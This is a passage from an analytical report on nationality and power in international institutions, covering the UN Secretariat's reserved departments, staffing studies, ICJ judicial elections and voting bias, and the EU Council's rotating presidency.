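| Peacekeeping | French since 1997 | Bernard Miyet (1997–2000), Jean-Marie Guéhenno (2000–08), Alain Le Roy (2008–11), Hervé Ladsous (2011–17), Jean-Pierre Lacroix (from 2017) |
| Political affairs | American since 2007 | Lynn Pascoe (2007–12), Jeffrey Feltman (2012–18), Rosemary DiCarlo (from 2018) |
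| Humanitarian affairs | British since 2007 | John Holmes (2007–10), Valerie Amos (2010–15), Stephen O'Brien (2015–17), Mark Lowcock (2017–21), Martin Griffiths (from 2021) |
| Economic and social affairs | Chinese since 2007 | Sha Zukang (2007–12), Wu Hongbo (2012–17), Liu Zhenmin (2017–22), Li Junhua (from 2022) |

Another Briton, Tom Fletcher, took over humanitarian affairs in 2024. Russians have run the UN's office in either Geneva or Vienna since 1993, and Russia also has a claim to the counter-terrorism office that Guterres created in 2017.

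Three of these four runs began in 2007, Ban's first year in office. Before that the departments had gone to other countries. A Briton, Kieran Prendergast, ran political affairs from 1997 to 2005, and a Norwegian, Jan Egeland, ran humanitarian affairs from 2003 to 2006. The custom therefore seems to be that each permanent member is guaranteed a senior post, and that the department is negotiable when a new Secretary-General arrives.

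That would fit Blue Smoke's account that permanent members have extracted promises of posts from candidates in exchange for their support. The timing does not prove a deal, since any new Secretary-General brings in new people, but the 2007 appointments drew complaints at the time. Other countries objected that Pascoe, who came to the political department straight from serving as US ambassador to Indonesia, was a State Department man.

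These departments have considerable discretion. The political department supplies much of the analysis that the Security Council uses, and the heads of peacekeeping missions report to the under-secretary-general in charge of peacekeeping. As with any reserved post, it is hard to test how much influence France or the United States gains from holding these posts.

Reserved posts are only part of what the permanent members receive. According to New York University figures cited by Blue Smoke, the five got more than 20 per cent of senior UN appointments from 1995 to 2022, though they make up less than 3 per cent of the membership. The United States got 11 per cent and the United Kingdom 5.3 per cent, which leaves around 4 per cent for China, France and Russia together. A guaranteed department probably matters more to those three than to the United States, which does well in competition for other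 posts. Between 2016 and 2022, 37 Americans received senior posts, compared with 34 nationals of all the Latin American and Caribbean states combined.

### Why the Assembly's resolutions have had little effect

In 1980 the General Assembly declared that no post should be "the exclusive preserve" of any state or group of states. In 1986 it asked the Secretary-General to try to replace each departing under-secretary-general with someone of another nationality, unless circumstances were exceptional. By 1992 this had become a general rule that no one should succeed a compatriot in a senior post. For some years the Assembly also required the Secretary-General to report on compliance. It last required such a report in its 2006–07 session, when three of the present runs were beginning.

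Later resolutions were milder. From 2009 the Assembly put more effort into the desirable ranges, and in 2017 and 2019 it said only that there should be no monopoly on senior posts "as a general rule". In 2021 it welcomed the Secretary-General's "ongoing efforts", although the same five states still held their posts.

One reason for the lack of effect is that the Assembly does not make these appointments. The Charter gives that power to the Secretary-General, under regulations that the Assembly sets, and the Assembly has loosened the rules. In resolution 51/226 of 1997, it repeated that no post belongs to any state, but also recognized the Secretary-General's discretion to fill the top two ranks outside the normal procedures. The UN's lawyers later called this discretion "vast" in a case before the UN's appeals tribunal.

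The Secretary-General also has more reason to satisfy the permanent members than to satisfy the Assembly. Taking a department away from a permanent member could lose the Secretary-General a second term, whereas the Assembly's resolutions carry no penalty, and ignoring them leads at worst to a critical paragraph in the next one.

The wording is also open to argument. According to Blue Smoke, permanent members with posts to protect tend to insist on the phrase "as a general rule", which allows them to treat each new appointment as an exception. Blue Smoke replies that an exception made every time for the same state cannot be an exception. That seems right as a reading of the text, but the Secretary-General is the one who applies it. Blue Smoke also proposes that the Assembly tell governments to stop lobbying for particular posts and require a prompt public explanation whenever a post passes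 between nationals of the same state.

### Which countries get senior posts

The reserved departments are a small part of the UN's senior staff. To see who held the rest, researchers worked through the UN's yearbooks from 1947 to 2007 and identified the nationality of the people in roughly 80 of the most senior Secretariat posts each year. They measured each country's excess representation as follows:

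excess representation = share of senior posts ÷ share of world population

A score of 1 means that a country's share of senior posts equals its share of the world's population. Small countries can score very high. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people and one post out of 80 scores 12.5, while a country with 5 per cent needs 50 posts for the same score. The ranking is therefore a better guide to which kinds of country do well than to which ones have the most influence. The top five were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. The United States was overrepresented and China heavily underrepresented.

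The researchers then asked which national characteristics predicted senior posts. To account for the Charter's criteria of competence and integrity, they included the size of each country's college-educated population and its freedom from corruption. Investment in diplomacy was the most reliable predictor. Democracy, income per person, the size of the economy, military spending and foreign aid were less consistent predictors. Governments can evidently improve their chances by spending on diplomats, and a rule about nationality does not prevent this.

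The United States' share of senior posts fell the most. It was 20 to 25 per cent in the 1950s and has declined since the 1960s. The posts went mostly to other rich democracies rather than to the growing middle-income countries. Western Europe and countries such as Canada and Australia had 18 per cent of the world's people and 41 per cent of the posts in 1965. By 2005 they had 13 per cent of the people and 45 per cent of the posts, so their share of posts had risen from about 2.3 to 3.5 times their share of population.

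Whether this reduced American influence depends on how closely the new officials' countries agreed with Washington. The researchers estimated this agreement from votes in the General Assembly. If every country had continued to vote as it did in 1950, the United States would have lost almost no influence, because its allies gained the posts it gave up. But the United States and those allies have voted less and less alike, particularly since the 1980s, so by this measure American influence in the Secretariat fell substantially. Even so, the senior staff came from countries that voted more like the United States than the world as a whole did.

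This is a better indicator of dilution than a count of Americans, but it is still indirect because it assumes that officials lean the way their governments vote and includes no decisions by the Secretariat. It is also not clear that rotation was the cause. The United States lost ground in open competition with countries that took diplomacy seriously, and the change in voting had nothing to do with staffing rules.

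### What an agency's leader leaves behind

Rotation of a top post might matter less if each holder fills the organization with compatriots. A study of 25 UN agencies from 1996 to 2022 tested whether this happens. The researchers recorded, for each country, agency and year, whether one of the country's nationals was the agency's head or deputy head, and how the number of its nationals on the staff changed in the following year. In simplified form, they estimated:

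growth in a country's staff = β × (had a leader the year before) + controls + country–agency effect + year effect

The country–agency effect removes anything constant about a pair, such as a long tradition of Swiss staff at an agency in Geneva. The year effect removes changes common to all countries. The estimate therefore comes from comparing the same country in the same agency with and without a leader from that country. The controls include the country's existing staff numbers, working-age population, economy, education and corruption.

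The estimate of β was about 0.04. Other things being equal, a country with 100 professional staff in an agency would have about 104 a year later if it had a leader there. Over five years, it would gain around 20 people if the effect stayed the same each year, though some of the study's estimates show the effect weakening after the first year.

Two checks support the result. Leaders had no significant effect on general service staff, support workers who are mostly hired locally and have little to do with policy. Staff numbers also showed no unusual rise before a leader arrived, so it is less likely that countries won the posts because their presence was already growing.

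Money seems to be part of the explanation. Agencies received larger voluntary contributions from countries with a national in the leadership, and larger contributions went with more professional staff from the donor. Governments can often supply people for the programmes they fund. The effect of leadership was larger in agencies that relied more on voluntary money, but the difference was not statistically significant. News reports of cooperation between an agency and a country increased when the country had a leader there, which suggests that joint projects and contacts also play a part.

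Leaders from high-income countries brought in more of their compatriots before 2010, but the effect weakened afterwards. For leaders from all other countries, the effect became statistically significant only after 2010. One possible reason is that agencies were under pressure to hire more people from developing countries, which would have made such appointments easier to justify.

Other countries' professional staff also tended to grow when the leader came from a state that voted like them in the General Assembly or belonged to the same regional body, such as the African Union. The study did not examine the post of Secretary-General separately, but if the same holds there, a regional turn may benefit the whole region. That would help explain why regions fight for a turn even though most of their members cannot win the post.

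New leaders do not normally dismiss their predecessors' recruits, so each turn may leave staff in place, and the countries that went first would benefit longest. In the raw totals, the number of professional staff from countries that had once had a leader kept growing, faster than for countries that had never had one but more slowly than for countries with a leader in office. These totals do not adjust for wealth or size, so they are weak evidence that the gains last. A reserved post still looks worse than a rotating one in this respect, because the same country keeps recruiting through it.

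The researchers also looked at whether agencies with staff concentrated in a few nationalities perform worse. They measured concentration by squaring each nationality's share of an agency's staff and adding the results, so an agency with ten equally represented nationalities would score 0.1 and one with a single nationality would score 1. Among the 14 agencies with usable performance ratings, those with higher concentration tended to have lower ratings. The researchers call this result only suggestive. The sample is small, and the ratings come from a donor network and five wealthy governments, which may have their own ideas of good performance. Struggling agencies may also find it harder to recruit from many countries.

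### The IMF and the World Bank

The IMF and the World Bank do not rotate their top posts among regions. Since both opened in 1946, a European has always led the Fund and an American has always led the Bank, apart from short interim periods. Neither founding treaty requires this. The custom rests on an understanding that Europe and the United States will support each other's candidates, and on their combined voting power. Votes depend largely on each member's financial stake, and Europe and the United States together hold nearly half of them in each institution.

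Other countries can nominate candidates and have done so. Agustín Carstens of Mexico stood against Christine Lagarde of France for the Fund in 2011, and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria stood against the American nominee for the Bank in 2012. Both lost. In 2019 the Fund's members kept to the unwritten rule that a European leads it, and abolished an age limit that would have ruled out Europe's candidate, Kristalina Georgieva of Bulgaria.

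A country can have power over an organization without holding its top post. The United States has never held the top post at the IMF, but its share of the votes lets it block the Fund's most important decisions. The post is still worth having, since Copelovitch and Rickard found that the Managing Director's political leaning appears to affect the labour-market conditions attached to loans. The permanent members are in a similar position at the UN. Their nationals cannot expect to become Secretary-General, but the veto protects their main interests, and their nationals also head departments.

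### Do reserved posts keep powerful members committed?

The usual defence of reserved posts is that the UN needs its most powerful members more than they need it. A government with one of its own people in charge of a department may take the UN more seriously, pay more, and help more readily when that person asks. When Amos took over humanitarian affairs in 2010, one insider thought it "unthinkable" for Britain not to have one of the top five jobs. On this view, keeping a major power involved is worth an occasional bad appointment.

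The study of 25 agencies offers some support, because a country's voluntary contributions rose when one of its nationals was in the leadership. But this applied to countries in general, so a rotating post could bring in extra money from each holder's country in turn. The case for a permanent reservation depends on the stronger claim that a powerful state would permanently withdraw money or cooperation if it lost the post.

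Recent American behaviour is some evidence against the argument that senior posts keep permanent members committed to the UN. Americans have run the political department since 2007, yet the United States has made deep cuts in its UN funding. It might have cut more, or sooner, without the post, but the post clearly did not secure the commitment that is supposed to justify it. Russia's membership is also evidence against the argument. No Russian led any of the 25 agencies between 1996 and 2022, yet Russia remained in the UN system throughout, although its veto was an obvious reason to stay.

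The defence also depends on what the powerful state gains. If it gains mainly prestige, a reserved post helps keep a large contributor interested and does little harm beyond excluding better candidates. If it gains influence over peacekeeping or political missions, the UN is sacrificing independence that Article 100 was meant to protect in return for the state's commitment. The secrecy of the bargaining makes it hard to tell which, but governments' interest in particular departments, and not just in the rank, suggests that they want more than prestige.

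Britain's move from political to humanitarian affairs suggests that a permanent member can accept a different department as long as it gets a senior one. As a compromise, the Secretary-General could therefore rotate the departments among the five, ending France's long hold on peacekeeping while still giving each member a senior post. That would fall well short of what the Assembly has asked for since 1980, because the other 188 members would have no better chance at those five posts.

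## The International Court of Justice: one judge per nationality

The permanent members owe much of their hold on senior UN posts to their veto over the choice of Secretary-General. They have no veto over the election of judges to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that settles legal disputes between states and advises UN bodies on legal questions. The Court also has a binding cap of one judge per nationality, while the Secretariat has no binding nationality cap.

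### The rules on nationality

Article 3 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice provides for 15 judges, "no two of whom may be nationals of the same State". They serve for nine years and may stand again, and five seats are up for election every three years. Article 2 requires the UN to elect judges "regardless of their nationality". Under Article 9, electors should also bear in mind that the Court as a whole should represent the world's main forms of civilization and principal legal systems. Electors can hardly follow both articles strictly, since they cannot ensure a range of legal systems without considering where candidates come from. The UN has resolved this by informally dividing the seats among regions.

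*Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice* (Oyarzabal, 2024) traces the cap to the Court's predecessor under the League of Nations. If two nationals of one state were both elected to that court, only the elder took a seat. The drafters of 1945 kept that rule and added the explicit limit in Article 3.

A person with two nationalities counts as a national of the state where he or she "ordinarily exercises civil and political rights". The drafters had in mind the British Commonwealth, where many lawyers could claim two nationalities. Dapo Akande, whom the UN elected to the Court in November 2026, is a dual UK-Nigerian national, according to the UK government's *UK candidate for the International Court of Justice election 2026*. If Akande counts as British, another Nigerian could serve on the Court with him.

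Under Article 31, a judge may hear a case that involves their own state, but the opposing state may then choose a judge for that case, known as an ad hoc judge. If neither side has a national on the Court, each may choose an ad hoc judge. Ad hoc judges vote on equal terms with the others and need not be nationals of the state that picks them. A dispute between two states can therefore come before as many as 17 judges.

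### One vote in 15

The cap limits any state, whether the United States or Jordan, to one vote in 15, or 6.7 per cent. In a dispute where both sides add a judge, each side has one vote in 17, or 5.9 per cent. That share is well below the American share of senior UN appointments.

The cap limits each state to one judge, but it does not stop a group of allied states from holding many seats. The League's court had much the same limit, yet 17 of its 31 judges over the years were European. The cap also does not make seats rotate. Poland had a judge from 1946 to 1993, and Japan has had one since 1976. Oyarzabal found that nationals of nine countries had filled seven or eight of the 15 seats at any time in the previous quarter-century, while 144 of the UN's 193 members had never had a judge.

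Until 2018, each permanent member of the Security Council had a judge by custom, the most the nationality cap allowed, so five states held a third of the Court. The idea that the great powers should have judges predates the UN. In 1920 Lord Phillimore, one of the jurists who designed the League of Nations' court, argued that it would lack "back bone" without the great powers, according to Oyarzabal's notes. The designers also gave the League's Council, which the great powers dominated, a separate vote on every judge.

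### How permanent members lost their seats

The ICJ has kept this double election. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both the General Assembly (97 of 193 members) and the Security Council (8 of 15), in secret ballots held at the same time. The veto does not apply. The Center on International Cooperation's *Electing ICJ Judges* (2026) notes that when five seats are open, exactly five candidates must reach a majority in each body. If six do, the members vote again on all the candidates.

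China was the first permanent member to go without a judge, from 1967 to 1985, but this is weak evidence of how strong the custom is. *Four new judges and one re-elected at the ICJ* (Lando, 2023) treats the gap as a special case tied to the dispute over who represented China. The earlier Chinese judges had come from the government in Taiwan, and in the 1970s states began to recognize the People's Republic as the holder of China's Council seat.

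*2017 ICJ election upends the status quo* (Sievers and Daws, 2018) gives a detailed account of the British defeat of 2017. Christopher Greenwood, the British judge, was seeking a second term, as was Dalveer Bhandari of India. Bhandari had expected an easy re-election until Lebanon's ambassador entered the race and won a seat that Asian states regarded as theirs. That left Greenwood and Bhandari competing for the last place. The Council preferred Greenwood and the Assembly preferred Bhandari, and repeated voting did not resolve the disagreement. Greenwood's vote in the Council fell from nine to eight, the minimum required, while Bhandari's reached 121 in the Assembly.

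Britain considered using a clause in the Statute that nobody had ever used for an ICJ election. After three unsuccessful meetings, either the Assembly or the Council may call a joint conference of six members, three from each, to propose one name for the empty seat. But the Council would have needed nine votes to request the conference, more than Greenwood now had, and the Assembly could still have rejected the result. And in the only precedent, from 1921, the conference passed over both rivals and proposed a third person. On 20 November Britain withdrew Greenwood, who still had a majority in the Council.

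Adding the elections of 2017, 2025 and 2026 to Oyarzabal's list gives nine clear disagreements between the General Assembly and the Security Council since 1987, and the Assembly's candidate won eight of them. Before 1967, each body's candidate had won three times and a compromise candidate once. The Statute gives the two bodies equal power, so the change must come from politics. One likely reason is that a few Council members can give way more easily than dozens of states in the Assembly.

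Russia's defeat in November 2023 was more complete, because its candidate failed in both bodies. Kirill Gevorgian, the Court's vice-president, got 77 votes in the Assembly, 20 short of a majority, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. The Council voted five times because six other candidates kept reaching the required eight votes for only five seats. Gevorgian never got more than six votes there, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Five Judges to International Court of Justice*. Romania, which had never had a judge on the Court, won a seat instead.

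A veto would have changed both outcomes by letting Britain and Russia block every rival to Greenwood and Gevorgian, although it could not have elected either judge. Under Article 13, judges stay in office until someone fills their place, so a permanent member with a veto could have kept its judge on the Court indefinitely.

Because the ballots are secret, nobody can be sure why states voted as they did. Oyarzabal suggests that Britain's decision to leave the European Union weakened its European support, and that it lost African votes because of a dispute over the Chagos Archipelago, which it had separated from Mauritius in 1965. He points to the invasion of Ukraine to explain Russia's loss. Both explanations are plausible, and in both cases the permanent member's standing fell before it lost the seat.

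### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Four Africans stood in the November 2025 election to replace a Somali judge who had resigned from the Court. In the Security Council's second round, Charles Jalloh of Sierra Leone won the eight votes he needed, but a majority in the General Assembly chose Phoebe Okowa of Kenya. In the next round the Council switched to Okowa by 8 votes to 7, and the Assembly backed her by 106 to 79, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Elects Phoebe Okowa of Kenya to International Court of Justice*.

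A year later, on 3 November 2026, five regular seats were open, held by judges from France, India, Jordan, Kenya and Brazil. France was the only Western country among them. A British victory would therefore probably cost another region a seat, as EJIL: Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026) pointed out. The first round went as follows:

| Candidate | Country | Assembly (97 needed) | Council (8 needed) |
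|---|---|---|---|
| Rena Lee | Singapore | 151 | 13 |
| François Alabrune | France | 146 | 13 |
| Dapo Akande | United Kingdom | 129 | 11 |
| Phoebe Okowa | Kenya | 117 | 6 |
| Mahmoud Hmoud | Jordan | 106 | 10 |
| Jin-Hyun Paik | South Korea | 92 | 7 |
| Charles Jalloh | Sierra Leone | 82 | 5 |
| Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez | Ecuador | 73 | 9 |
| Luz Ibáñez Carranza | Peru | 5 | 0 |

Lee, Alabrune, Akande and Hmoud won seats in the first round. For the fifth seat, the Assembly favored Okowa and the Council favored Vázquez-Bermúdez, though his lead in the Council seems to have come from a split between the two African candidates. In the second round, his Council votes fell to three. He, Paik and Jalloh then withdrew, and Okowa beat Ibáñez Carranza in the third round, according to a Chinese-language report by Shang (2026), *联合国新选出5名国际法院法官*. All five terms begin on 6 February 2027 (Xinhua, *5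 jurists elected judges of Int'l Court of Justice*, 2026).

France thus kept its seat and Britain returned after nine years. All five permanent members except Russia will have a judge. The custom no longer guarantees them a seat, but their candidates remain very strong. Akande and Alabrune had more nominations than anyone else, and each won comfortably in the Assembly, where every country has one vote.

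Britain's return brings the Western group back to five judges. The seat comes from Latin America and the Caribbean, which loses Brazil's judge and will have only one, from Mexico. In 2024 Oyarzabal counted six "Western" judges by adding those from Eastern European members of the European Union to those from the Western group. The same method gives seven in 2027, one short of a majority. The nationality cap does not prevent this, because each of the seven will come from a different state.

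### Do judges favour their own state?

The value of a seat depends partly on whether judges vote for their own governments. *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) covers the Court's cases from 1946 to 2004. It compares judges who had a tie to one of the parties with judges who had none, based on whether each sided with the applicant (the state that brought the case) or the respondent. Judges voted for their home state, or the state that had appointed them, about 90 per cent of the time.

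Suppose each side has a judge and both judges vote on the same claim. If they agree, one votes for their own state and the other votes against theirs, whichever side has the better case. Judges who ignored nationality would therefore back their own state about half the time, 40 percentage points below the 90 per cent rate. To reach 90 per cent, the two judges would have to disagree, each backing their own state, in at least four of every five such cases.

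The harder test concerns judges with no tie to either side. For these, Posner and de Figueiredo measured how similar the judge's country was to each party. For democracy, for example:

closeness to applicant = |judge's state − respondent| − |judge's state − applicant|

If the judge's country scores 8 on a democracy scale, the applicant 9 and the respondent −4, the judge's country is 12 points from the respondent and 1 point from the applicant. The result is 12 − 1 = 11, so the judge's country is much more like the applicant. They found strong evidence that judges favoured countries about as rich as their own, and some sign that they favoured those with a similar political system or culture. Belonging to the same region or to NATO made no significant difference.

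Later work mostly supports the finding on home states but disagrees about the other findings. A follow-up on cases from 2005 to 2016 again found that judges favoured their home or appointing states, and also countries that shared their language. *Birds of a Feather*, a dissertation on votes from 1946 to 2015, found that judges from the same region or military alliance voted together, which contradicts the 2005 study. Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used a statistical model to place judges on a scale by how often they vote alike. The judges' positions resembled those of their home states in General Assembly votes. Dyevre used only votes on which the judges disagreed, so the result does not cover questions on which the Court was unanimous.

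Defenders of the Court can reasonably reply that states tend to settle disputes with an obvious answer, so the cases that reach judgment are often close ones on which honest judges can differ. Judges from similar countries may also reach similar conclusions because they had similar legal training. Similar training could explain much of the voting by judges with no tie to either side, since wealth, language and legal tradition tend to go together.

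Neither reply fully explains the 90 per cent. Honest judges might well disagree in a close case, but that gives them no reason to side with their own countries so often. A better explanation for part of it is that governments choose ad hoc judges whose views they already know. Il Ro Suh's count of votes from 1922 to 1967 fits this. Ad hoc judges sided with the government that had chosen them about 91 per cent of the time, while permanent judges sided with their home state about 70 per cent of the time, which is lower but still well above half.

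### Can one vote decide a case?

The Court decides by a majority of the judges present, and its President has a casting vote in a tie. One judge can therefore decide a case. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven over claims by Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, and the President's casting vote defeated the claims.

One judge's vote rarely decides a case, however. In November 2026 the Court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. EJIL: Talk!'s *International Court of Justice* page noted that the Court does not usually split so heavily. Even if one judge in the majority had changed sides, the result would have been the same, by eight votes to seven.

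In disputes between two states, the ad hoc system also largely cancels out judges' loyalty to their home governments. If each side has a judge who supports it, the other 13 to 15 judges decide the case. Judges' preference for countries similar to their own does not cancel out, because nothing balances the number of judges whose countries resemble each party. So the regional make-up of the Court probably affects the result more than whether a particular state has a judge.

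Votes may understate a judge's influence. The judges deliberate in secret, and a persuasive one may win over colleagues or soften the wording of a judgment. The voting studies cannot detect this if everyone votes the same way.

### What Britain and Russia lost

If Britain had been a party to a dispute between February 2018 and February 2027, when it had no elected judge on the Court, it could have chosen an ad hoc judge and so kept a vote. It gave up a vote only in other countries' disputes and, usually, in advisory opinions, which normally have no parties and so give no state the right to add a judge.

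The advisory opinion on the Chagos Archipelago is the best test of whether losing its judge hurt Britain. Britain opposed the request for the opinion, and in 2019 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain should end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Bhandari, who had won the seat Greenwood wanted, voted with the majority, so a British judge in that seat could at most have made the vote 12 to 2. Having a judge had not prevented the request either, since the General Assembly made it in June 2017, when Greenwood was still on the Court.

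It is too early to tell for Russia. Gevorgian left in February 2024, and Article 13 requires departing judges to finish cases they have begun. Russia can also choose an ad hoc judge in any dispute it is party to. It was the respondent in all nine of its cases up to 2024.

The permanent members can protect themselves more effectively by withholding consent. The Court can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, in a treaty, by agreement or through a general declaration. Of the five, only Britain has a general declaration in force, and China has never been a party to a dispute there. Many other states have used the Court without having a judge on it. Oyarzabal found that countries that had never had one brought 93 of its 162 cases.

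The defeats of Britain in 2017 and Russia in 2023 reduced the permanent members' influence over who sits on the Court. Both governments plainly wanted to keep their judges and failed. There is no comparable evidence that the Court's judgments became less favourable to either of them. The change in membership was due to the voting rules rather than the nationality cap, which had been in force throughout the decades when every permanent member could count on a seat.

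### Reforms that need no change to the Statute

Amending the Statute requires ratification by all five permanent members, so Oyarzabal proposes four changes that the UN could make without it.

The most ambitious proposal is for the Assembly to redistribute the seats by resolution. The Western, African and Asia-Pacific groups would have three seats each, and the Latin American and Eastern European groups two each. The remaining two would rotate every nine years among all the groups except the Eastern European one. This would cut the Western group from five seats to three or four, but France, Britain and the United States could take the first three, leaving Germany and Australia to compete for one seat at best. The permanent members might therefore lose nothing. A resolution also cannot bind how states vote in a secret ballot.

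Another proposal concerns judges who die or resign before their term ends. The judge's country often claims the right to supply a successor. Up to 2022, its candidate faced opponents in ten such elections and won eight. Oyarzabal wants the Assembly to remind states that Article 2 rules out any such right. The reminder would open up some seats, but none of the ten contested seats belonged to a permanent member. The practice may also be weaker than these results suggest, since in 2025 a Jordanian replaced a Lebanese judge and a Kenyan replaced a Somali.

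He also proposes independent vetting and public hearings, as the International Criminal Court already has. Panels of lawyers in each country, called national groups, nominate the candidates. This is meant to keep governments at a distance, but they are still involved. The UK government's *Professor Dapo Akande*, a campaign brochure for the national group's candidate, opens with a foreword by the Prime Minister. Hearings would make it more embarrassing to vote for a weak candidate from a powerful country, but they would do little against a powerful country with a strong one, and large foreign ministries have the resources to prepare their candidates well.

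Finally, Oyarzabal objects that Security Council members vote twice, once in each body. If they agreed to abstain in the Assembly, a candidate would still need 97 votes there, but from the remaining 178 states, which would make deadlock more likely. Abstaining would not have changed the outcome for Greenwood. Even if all 15 Council members had been among Bhandari's 121 supporters, Bhandari would still have had 106 votes.

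## The European Union: a rotating Council presidency and one commissioner per state

The presidency of the Council of the European Union (EU), one of the EU's main posts, passes to a different member state every six months on a fixed schedule. In the Council, ministers from the 27 governments amend and adopt laws. Malta's turn is as long as Germany's, and neither can campaign for a longer one. By contrast, states win seats on the International Court of Justice by campaigning for votes, which favours those with large foreign ministries.

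The European Commission proposes almost all EU laws, and the Council adopts most of them jointly with the elected European Parliament. On most subjects the Council can act by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Rotating the Council presidency does not change these voting rules.

### What the chair controls

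The treaties require equal rotation and give the president the power to convene the Council, but they say little else about the presidency. *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (Häge, 2019) traces most of its powers to custom and the Council's own rules. Officials from the presidency country chair most of the Council's meetings, from those of ministers down to the working parties that settle most of a law's details. *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* (Häge, 2017) divides the resulting influence into two kinds.

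Scheduling power is control over which groups meet, when and for how long. Months before a presidency begins, the future chairs of working parties request more meeting rooms and interpreters than the Council has, and one official from the presidency country chooses among the requests, largely according to that country's priorities. Any government, or the Commission, can insist on adding an item to the ministers' agenda, but they have little reason to do so because a new chair will arrive within six months.

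Proposal-making power is the chair's influence over the content of a law. The chair maintains the negotiating text, drafts compromises and judges when there is enough agreement to call a vote. In private meetings known as confessionals, it learns what each government would accept. It then negotiates with the Parliament on the Council's behalf.

The Council's handbook for presidencies allows a chair to set its own priorities, but instructs it to be "neutral and impartial" in negotiations. This distinction makes sense because other states lose little if Finland gives more time to one subject for six months, whereas a slanted compromise text harms the states it is slanted against.

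### Three-country programmes and the Lisbon Treaty

Each presidency lasts six months, but laws can take years to pass. Since a 2006 change to the Council's rules, the countries holding the presidency have worked in groups of three. Each group agrees an 18-month programme, and each country then writes its own for its six months. Ireland, which holds the presidency in the second half of 2026, is in a group with Lithuania and Greece.

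The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, took the most prestigious work away from the rotating presidency. The European Council, where presidents and prime ministers set the EU's general direction, now has its own president, who serves a two-and-a-half-year term, renewable once. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, chairs the meetings of foreign ministers. Governments wanted continuity on subjects that run for years, and each country's turn came less often as the union grew.

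Leaders' bargains and foreign policy, which large states care about most, are therefore largely outside the rotation. But those states have not taken over the new presidency, whose four holders have come from Belgium (twice), Poland and Portugal. The rotating chair kept the legislative work. Vaznonytė finds in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* that the chair remains central to that work because the Council, Parliament and Commission now settle so many laws in three-way talks.

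### How to test whether the chair gets its way

Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, described cases from 1999 to 2001 in which chairs put new issues on the agenda, gave others more or less priority, or kept them off. This challenged the view, long held by most scholars, that the presidency was "responsibility without power". On that view, a country took on a great deal of work, and might even make extra concessions because it wanted to look neutral and productive. Cases like Tallberg's are hard to assess, because a country that got what it wanted might have got it without holding the presidency.

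Researchers therefore needed a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. For 66 Commission proposals from around 1999 and 2000, they asked experts to place each of the 15 governments of the time on a scale from 0 to 100 for every disputed issue. The experts also rated how much each government cared. One common prediction is an average of the positions, in which powerful and interested states count for more:

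predicted outcome = sum of (importance × voting power × position) ÷ sum of (importance × voting power)

In an invented example, three states are negotiating an emissions limit for vans, and State C chairs the talks. On the scale used here, 0 means no new limit and 100 means the strictest limit anyone wants.

| State | Position | Voting power | Importance | Weight (power × importance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
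| A | 20 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| C (chair) | 90 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The predicted outcome is (200 × 20 + 200 × 50 + 100 × 90) ÷ 500 = 46, which is 44 points from C's position of 90. If the Council agrees on 55, the result is 35 points from C's position, closer than predicted, so it counts as a success for C.

It may still have been luck. If the Parliament wanted a limit of 80, it may have pushed the result up, and C happened to want the same thing. A good test therefore accounts for whether the Commission and the Parliament supported a state's position. It also covers many issues, to see whether states succeed more often when they hold the chair than when they don't.

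The weighted average assumes that everyone wants a deal and will compromise, while a second model assumes hard bargaining. Suppose there are seven states with one vote each, any change needs five votes, and all seven want to move the same way from the present law. The five most eager states can pass a change, but only if the least eager of the five accepts it. That state can insist on its own position, so the model predicts that position as the outcome.

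### What the studies found

Thomson (2008), in *The council presidency in the European Union*, measured how far each state's position was from the final law, allowing for the state's voting power and how extreme its position was. Laws were closer to the position of the state that held the presidency when they were adopted than to the positions of other states. Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, reports that this result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard.

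Warntjen used the same expert data but objected to comparing distances across issues. On an EU education programme, 100 points on one issue was the difference between no money and €2.5 billion. On another it was the difference between two phrases, "European Dimension of Education" and "European Education Area". Warntjen therefore recorded only whether a state did better than predicted, on 94 issues, and tried both models. The estimated chances of doing better were as follows:

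| Prediction used | Commission supports the state? | Not in the chair | In the chair at final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | No | 14.5% | 30.8% |
| Hard bargaining | Yes | 32.4% | 55.7% |
| Compromise | No | 28.2% | 43.7% |
| Compromise | Yes | 49.9% | 66.3% |

Holding the chair at the final stage added between 15 and 23 percentage points, about as much as having the Commission's support. That is a large effect for a post that earlier scholars thought powerless. But holding the chair when the Commission introduced a proposal, or when ministers first reached political agreement, gave a state no reliable advantage. Schalk and colleagues, in *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (2007), also found a gain only in the final stages.

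The effect may appear at the end of a negotiation because by then the chair knows a lot about what others will accept, and everyone is short of time. But it may also be smaller than it looks, because the chair has some control over which negotiations end during its term. A chair that dislikes where a law is heading can leave it for the next country. The laws adopted in its six months would then be the ones it was happy with anyway, and it would look influential without having changed them. Warntjen accepts that the presidency may affect when laws pass rather than what they contain.

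Britain had serious reservations about a law limiting working hours, and during its Council presidency in 1992 it stalled the negotiations instead of trying to rewrite the text. The Council adopted the law in 1993. Although Britain was a large state, it could get little more than a delay because the presidency rotates.

States may also change their own positions. *The Presidency Effect* starts from the observation that governments shift their votes and even their policies before and during their presidencies. A chair that moves towards the majority will end up close to the result, and a researcher who records its position only after the move will mistake this closeness for influence.

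Studies of EU spending partly avoid these problems, because a chair has less freedom to choose when budget talks happen. Häge cites one study which found that countries in the chair during budget negotiations received a larger share of EU transfers, and another which found that they steered more development aid to their former colonies. Because the calendar is fixed, this is fairly good evidence that holding the chair caused these effects. It is still unclear why other governments allow this, since they can see who gets the money and could outvote the chair.

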